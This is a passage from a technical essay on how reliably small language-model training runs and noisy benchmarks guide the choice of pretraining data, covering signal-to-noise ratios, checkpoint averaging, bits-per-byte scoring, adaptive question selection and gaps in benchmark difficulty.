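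The 7B result depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had the noisiest loss and the largest error, 23.7%. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published figures falls to about 0.33. For the complete forecast, which is the one a team would use, the correlation is about 0.32 even with WinoGrande included. With so few benchmarks, noise in a small model is a reasonable warning sign but not a dependable estimate of the error.

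### How the ratio changes with model size

A benchmark's usefulness changes as models improve. HellaSwag's SNR falls from 39.8 at the level of OLMo 2 1B, which has roughly 1.5 billion parameters, to 8.2 at 32 billion. The SNR of Minerva MATH 500, a 500-question version of Minerva MATH, rises from 0.91 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.45 at 7 billion.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
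| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

SocialIQA becomes less useful because larger models all get similar scores. By 32 billion parameters, its ratio is below the 2.8 that eight equally good models would produce by chance, so it can hardly distinguish between models of that size. The mathematics and programming tests are too hard for many of the smallest models, whose low scores make the relative noise very large.

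Averaging benchmarks doesn't always help. Across model sizes, the SNR of AI2's average over knowledge benchmarks is 17.7, 1.6, 9.8 and 1.0. Changes in noise explain most of these swings. Noise rises from 0.5% of the score at 13B to 5.6% at 32B. One or two stray checkpoints could be responsible, as with MMLU.

These large-model ratios are also less directly relevant to choosing a corpus, because the signal comes from unrelated open models. More importantly, AI2 measured decision accuracy only up to 1 billion parameters, so it has no evidence linking SNR to correct choices at these larger sizes. The table can still show that a benchmark has become too easy or is still too hard.

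### When the better corpus changes

Small experiments alone can't establish that the best corpus stays the best as models grow. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that researchers have to use larger models to check whether results from small stand-in models extend to other sizes or training recipes. It cites some successes, including an accurate forecast for a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. But most scaling laws forecast loss on held-out text, which changes more smoothly with size than many benchmark scores do.

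The ranking of two corpora can change even when model size stays the same. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* compared the DCLM corpus with a version that had more repetitive text removed, training a 125-million-parameter model on each at two similar learning rates. The original corpus gave better results on held-out text and on the average of five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the other version did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

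A simplified calculation suggests why. After one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on held-out text changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the training loss, $\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}$ that of the held-out loss, and $H$ the curvature of the held-out loss. The first term is larger when learning from the corpus also helps with the held-out text. The second grows with the square of the learning rate. One corpus can therefore be better when $\eta$ is very small and worse when it is larger.

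The researchers address this by training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 corpora with target models of up to 1 billion parameters, tuning the target's training settings separately for each corpus. At normal learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models on held-out loss was below 0.75. At the lower rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models. Rankings on nearly all the individual text domains and benchmarks also improved. The supporting proof covers only a simplified type of network, but the experiments included more than 20,000 training runs.

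A benchmark could have a high SNR at both learning rates and still rank the corpora in opposite orders, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on SNR alone. The researchers also criticize DataDecide for using the same training settings for every corpus, since companies normally tune a large model's settings to its data. DataDecide's decision accuracy of about 80% therefore measures how often small and large models agree under standard settings. Their agreement after tuning may be higher or lower.

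Forecasting presents a similar difficulty. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores rise in a straight line once the loss on held-out text is transformed. Only 18 tasks (39%) closely followed this pattern. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

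The 61% figure doesn't necessarily apply to AI2's method, which uses the loss on the correct answers rather than on general text and fits an S-curve that can capture some sudden jumps a straight line can't. The trends also depended on the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean trend among the DataDecide models. In another comparison, changing only the held-out text used to measure loss reversed which of two training corpora seemed better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. A team can't tell from low noise on a benchmark which kind of trend to expect.

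A different explanation for disappointing forecasts is that researchers don't tune their small models enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They found no scaling law with four combinations of training settings per size, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. The share of random combinations that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

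This might help explain why scaling laws did no better than simple rankings in DataDecide, which took the settings for each model size from a general rule instead of searching for the best ones. More tuning wouldn't remove every problem, though. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes.

They also doubt that their approach will work for choosing data. For models trained on the same corpus, a lower loss on held-out text goes with better abilities, so researchers can compare designs by loss and largely ignore noisy benchmarks. Changing the corpus breaks this link, so teams choosing between corpora still need benchmarks and have more reason than others to care about their quality.

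"Signal and Noise" connects the signal-to-noise ratio and noise only to decision accuracy and scaling-law error, and it studies only the noise that arises during training. It leaves open whether the ratio is informative about abilities that appear only in large models, and how much evaluation details such as prompt format affect predictions from small experiments.

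## Three ways to make a noisy benchmark more reliable

*Signal and Noise* tests three ways to make a noisy benchmark more reliable: keeping only the subtasks with a high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), averaging scores over several checkpoints, and scoring models on the probability they assign to the correct answer instead of on accuracy. Switching to probabilities had by far the largest effect, but it also changes what the benchmark measures.

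### Keeping the best subtasks

Many benchmarks are averages of smaller tests. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects, and a subject that doesn't separate models dilutes the signal from the others. If two models differ by 4 points on subject A and not at all on subject B, and scores on each subject have independent noise of 1 point, the gap on A alone is four times the noise. Averaging A and B halves the gap to 2 points but only reduces the noise to 0.71, so the ratio falls to 2.8. If the model that leads on A were also 4 points better on B, averaging would raise the ratio to 5.7.

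AI2 calculated the SNR of every subtask, then added subtasks to a subset one at a time, from highest SNR to lowest. This procedure is "greedy" because it ignores how well each subtask complements those already chosen. For comparison, the researchers averaged the results of adding subtasks in ten random orders. A subset of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher SNR than the full benchmark, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. For AutoBencher, the synthetic benchmark, a subset of six subtasks had a decision accuracy 5 points higher than the full set. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so these gains amount to about 8 and 15 more pairs decided correctly.

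The gains are probably somewhat overstated. The paper mentions no separate models for testing, so AI2 seems to have used the same models to choose the subtasks and to measure the benefit. Among 57 subjects, a few will separate these particular models well by luck, and sorting by SNR ranks those subjects higher. The random orders control for the number of subtasks but not for this luck. A fairer test would choose the subjects using half the corpora and measure decision accuracy on the other half.

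The paper's formula for decision accuracy uses the same score for small and large models, so small models' results on the 16-subject MMLU subset were presumably used to predict how large models rank on that same subset. A team that cares about all of MMLU would need to know how well the subset predicts the full score.

The researchers suspected that a low SNR might be a symptom of bad questions. They turned to MMLU Redux, a project that rechecked MMLU's answers, and found 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of the questions. Ten of these were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest SNR. If errors and SNR were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

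$$\frac{20 \times 20}{57} \approx 7,$$

and an overlap of ten or more would happen about 7.5% of the time. This assumes that AI2 ranked all 57 subjects. The first release of MMLU Redux covered only 30 of them, and if the ranking had been limited to those 30, ten would be the smallest overlap possible. A low SNR is a good reason to check a subject's questions, but this is weak evidence that they are wrong.

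### More questions, or better-chosen ones

Adding questions can make a benchmark less noisy, but only up to a point. AI2 drew random subsets of questions from six benchmarks and recalculated their signal-to-noise ratio, decision accuracy and forecast error. All six improved up to about 1,000 questions, and some improved little after that. AutoBencher has over 30,000 questions, yet its scores varied more between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy.

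A simple model explains why. Some changes between checkpoints affect single questions and average out, while others, such as a shift towards answering "yes", affect many questions at once:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{N} + \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2$$

If $\sigma_{\text{question}}$ is 30 points and $\sigma_{\text{shared}}$ is half a point, the noise is 1.07 points with 1,000 questions, 0.58 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 30,000. Adding the last 20,000 questions reduces the noise by only about 0.05 points.

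Several of the same researchers developed a method that picks different questions for each model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrowed it from adaptive exams, in which a correct answer leads to a harder question. They assume that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

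where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The information a question provides about $\theta$ is $a^2p(1-p)$. This is $0.25a^2$ if the model has an even chance of answering correctly, but only about $0.05a^2$ if its chance is 95%. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of $\theta$ and picks the most informative remaining question.

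The researchers estimated $a$ and $b$ from the results of 102 models, then tested the method on checkpoints of six others. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same ability, and how much the model's score fluctuated during training. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | Rank distance, 50 questions | Variation, 50 questions | Rank distance, 500 questions | Variation, 500 questions |
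|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 15.2 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Ability estimated from random questions | 11.1 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Ability estimated from chosen questions | 8.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Estimating ability produces most of the improvement in agreement between benchmarks, while choosing the questions produces most of the reduction in noise. The method also avoids mislabelled questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in a set chosen by the method.

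This evidence is stronger in one way than the evidence for filtering by SNR, because Hofmann and colleagues tested on new models and checked the results against a second benchmark. However, they didn't test whether their method helps choose between corpora. The method also needs regular updates, because it can't rank questions by difficulty if none of the 102 models could answer them. This makes it less precise for models that are better than all 102.

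### Averaging over checkpoints

A model's last checkpoint may happen to be unusually good or bad, so averaging the last few gives a steadier score. If $k$ checkpoints each have noise $s$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the noise of their average is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

If the noise in a single checkpoint's score is $s$, averaging the scores of five checkpoints cuts it to $0.45s$ when their noise is independent, but only to $0.77s$ when the correlation between checkpoints is 0.5. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of luck that affects a whole training run, such as a good random seed.

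AI2 averaged bits-per-byte scores over the last five checkpoints of DataDecide's 60-million-parameter models, its 1-billion-parameter models, or both. When the researchers ranked corpora by their average score on 30 benchmarks, averaging over checkpoints at both sizes raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%, or about seven more of the 300 corpus pairs ranked correctly. Averaging over only the small models' checkpoints raised it to 70.7%.

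The effect on individual benchmarks was much smaller. The paper reports improvement on "all but two tasks", but its main table shows ten gains, five losses and five ties among 20 benchmarks, with no change larger than 1.6 points. All eleven mathematics and programming tests are ties, including those that appear only in the appendix. Averaging is unlikely to leave all of them unchanged, so AI2 may have had only one checkpoint per model for these tests.

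With the benchmarks' usual scores, averaging raised decision accuracy from 62% to 77% for the 30-benchmark average, but lowered it from 62% to 50% for an average over tests with written answers. No single benchmark changed by as much as 3 points. The large changes in the two averages may therefore come from a few stray scores, and the 15-point gain is a poor guide to what another team should expect.

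Averaging the small models' checkpoints also reduced the error of scaling-law forecasts on 20 of 30 benchmarks. The error on GSM8K fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points, but on four of the 20 the improvement was only 0.01 points. On one harder variant of GSM8K, the scaling-law curve fit badly even with averaging, and the error rose from 27 to 84 points.

A team may also want to stop a training run early if it is clearly losing to another. AI2 tested this by comparing the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models partway through training with their final ranking. The researchers ranked the models by an exponential moving average of all their scores so far, which gives recent scores more weight, rather than by their scores at a single checkpoint. This predicted the final ranking better at almost every point in training. It is a convincing use of averaging because the extra scores come from runs the team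 is already monitoring, but the test doesn't show whether the winner would still win at a larger size.

### Scoring the probability of the answer

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, even if one model came much closer than another. Suppose a competition problem has a 100-byte solution, and one model gives that solution a probability of $2^{-60}$ while another gives it $2^{-50}$. Neither is likely to write it, so both may score zero. But bits-per-byte (BPB), the loss that AI2's scaling laws use, is 0.6 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, and lower is better. BPB therefore shows small improvements long before a model can solve the problem.

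AI2 compared BPB with each benchmark's primary metric, its usual score. The table below shows the SNR for 1-billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy of using 150-million-parameter models to predict the larger models' ranking.

| Benchmark | SNR, primary | SNR, BPB | Decision accuracy, primary | Decision accuracy, BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
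| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BBH | 3.6 | 2.5 | 64.7% | 55.0% |

The paper reports better decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks and lower forecast error on 73%. The 90% seems to include two ties, since the full table shows improvements on 25 of the 30 benchmarks. That is still far more than filtering or averaging achieved, and the largest gains are on mathematics and programming, where small models solve almost no problems.

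SNR and decision accuracy sometimes moved in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, SNR rose almost eightfold while decision accuracy fell slightly. On WinoGrande, SNR fell while decision accuracy rose by 25 points. BoolQ has one of the highest SNRs in BPB but still ranks more than a third of the pairs incorrectly. SNR is therefore a poor way to choose between BPB and accuracy on any one benchmark, even if SNR and decision accuracy usually improve together.

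The relative error of forecasts rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy. The 13-billion-parameter model's BPB on SQuAD is only about 0.15, so a forecast that is off by 0.05 has a relative error of about a third.

A simple average of BPB can give too much weight to benchmarks with high values. The same model's BPB is between 4 and 5 on BBH and DROP, but about 1.2 or less on the other benchmarks in the paper's table. Those two would have about a third of the total weight, and they are among the worst at ranking corpora. This may be why the average over all 30 benchmarks ranks corpora less reliably than most of the benchmarks in it.

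### Does a better BPB mean a better score?

The formula for decision accuracy uses one score for both model sizes, which suggests that AI2 ranked the large models by BPB as well. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore almost certainly doesn't mean that the small models' BPB predicts which large models solve more problems.

DataDecide supports this reading. Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer in small models to predict the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models. On HumanEval and MBPP, decision accuracy rose from a trivial level to about 80%, lower than the 95% in *Signal and Noise* but still very useful. On the mathematics benchmarks Minerva MATH and GSM8K, decision accuracy stayed close to trivial, and it passed 80% only when the researchers ranked the large models by probability too.

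The 1-billion-parameter models' ranking by accuracy on Minerva MATH may be mostly luck, in which case neither BPB nor any other measure could predict it. Their usual scores have an SNR of 1.9, below the 3.9 that 25 equally good models would produce by chance. Finding out whether BPB is a poor predictor here would require models large enough to solve a fair share of the problems, trained on many different corpora.

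More generally, BPB calls for caution because it ignores the wrong answers. If training raises the probability of the right option from 1% to 2% and a wrong option from 2% to 5%, BPB improves but the model still picks the wrong one. Magnusson and colleagues found that the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted rankings about as well as the probability of the right option did. They suggest that this total may reflect how much text from the benchmark's subject area a model was trained on.

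That is useful to know about a small model, because a model has to know a subject before it can answer questions on it. But on some benchmarks, accuracy predicted better than these probabilities once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target's computation. BPB is therefore best suited to small models that score near chance, and accuracy is the better choice once it starts to separate a team's models.

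### How AI2 used the framework for Olmo 3

AI2 largely followed this approach for its next family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes OlmoBaseEval, a collection of 43 tasks for making decisions about base models. It has an "Easy" suite for small models, which uses BPB, and a "Main" suite for the final training run and later stages, which uses the usual scores.

To choose the tasks, the team measured noise over the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and signal among ten outside models trained with similar amounts of computation. They dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between the more and less common answers. They also replaced 1,000-question samples with full benchmarks where they could. This is compatible with the finding about benchmark size, since using more of the existing questions requires only computation, even if they help little.

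CruxEval tests whether a model can predict what a piece of code will output, or which input would produce a given output. The team considered this a relevant ability that their other tests didn't measure, but CruxEval was so noisy that it would have dominated the programming average. They took it out of the average and tracked it separately.

The Olmo 3 team used BPB to choose the model's training data. They trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures of data, fitted a formula that predicts each task's BPB from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average, while limiting how often any source could repeat. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen mixture lowered BPB from 0.719 to 0.617 on mathematics and from 0.592 to 0.489 on programming, compared with using the sources in their natural proportions.

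These comparisons still use BPB, so they don't show how much accuracy improved. Ettinger and colleagues checked that models with a better BPB on the Easy suite tended to do better on the Main suite. But if the models in such a check differ widely in ability, almost any sensible measure will rank them similarly, and choosing between two similar mixtures is much harder.

### A steady score can still miss an ability

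A benchmark can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Removing CruxEval makes the programming average less noisy, but the average would then not show the benefit of a training corpus that only improved a model's ability to predict what code does. Filtering MMLU carries a similar risk. Small models score near chance on the hardest subjects, so these subjects have little signal and are likely to be removed first, even if they matter most for the large model.

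Recent work on benchmark difficulty makes this problem more precise. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated how hard the questions in 25 benchmarks are, mostly from the answers of 12 models with between 1.7 and 397 billion parameters. They placed the questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the widest stretch without any questions:

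$$G = \max_j \left(z_{(j+1)} - z_{(j)}\right)$$

Here $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \dots$ are the difficulties in increasing order, with 0 and 1 added at the ends. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. Most of these were small, such as the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with 30 questions and a gap of 0.179. HumanEval, with 164 questions, had a gap of 0.165.

Sun and colleagues proved that a benchmark isn't guaranteed to detect an improvement confined to a range of difficulty no wider than $G$. In the worst case, the whole improvement falls inside the gap and the score doesn't change. Rerunning the benchmark or averaging checkpoints can't help, because both use the same questions. Fluid Benchmarking can't help either, because it can only choose from existing questions.

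The worst case is rather artificial, because a model that improves on problems of one difficulty will usually improve a little on slightly easier and harder ones, and the benchmark would detect that. The difficulty scale also comes from models far stronger than those in DataDecide, so a gap on it may not matter for small base models. HumanEval did very well in AI2's experiments, with a decision accuracy of 95.7% in BPB. But neither that figure nor its SNR of 25.1 could have revealed the gap, because both depend only on models' total scores.

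The remedy in this case is to write new questions. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions until they reached a difficulty the benchmark lacked, and people checked the final versions. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks shrank the combined width of the three largest gaps in difficulty by 33% on average.
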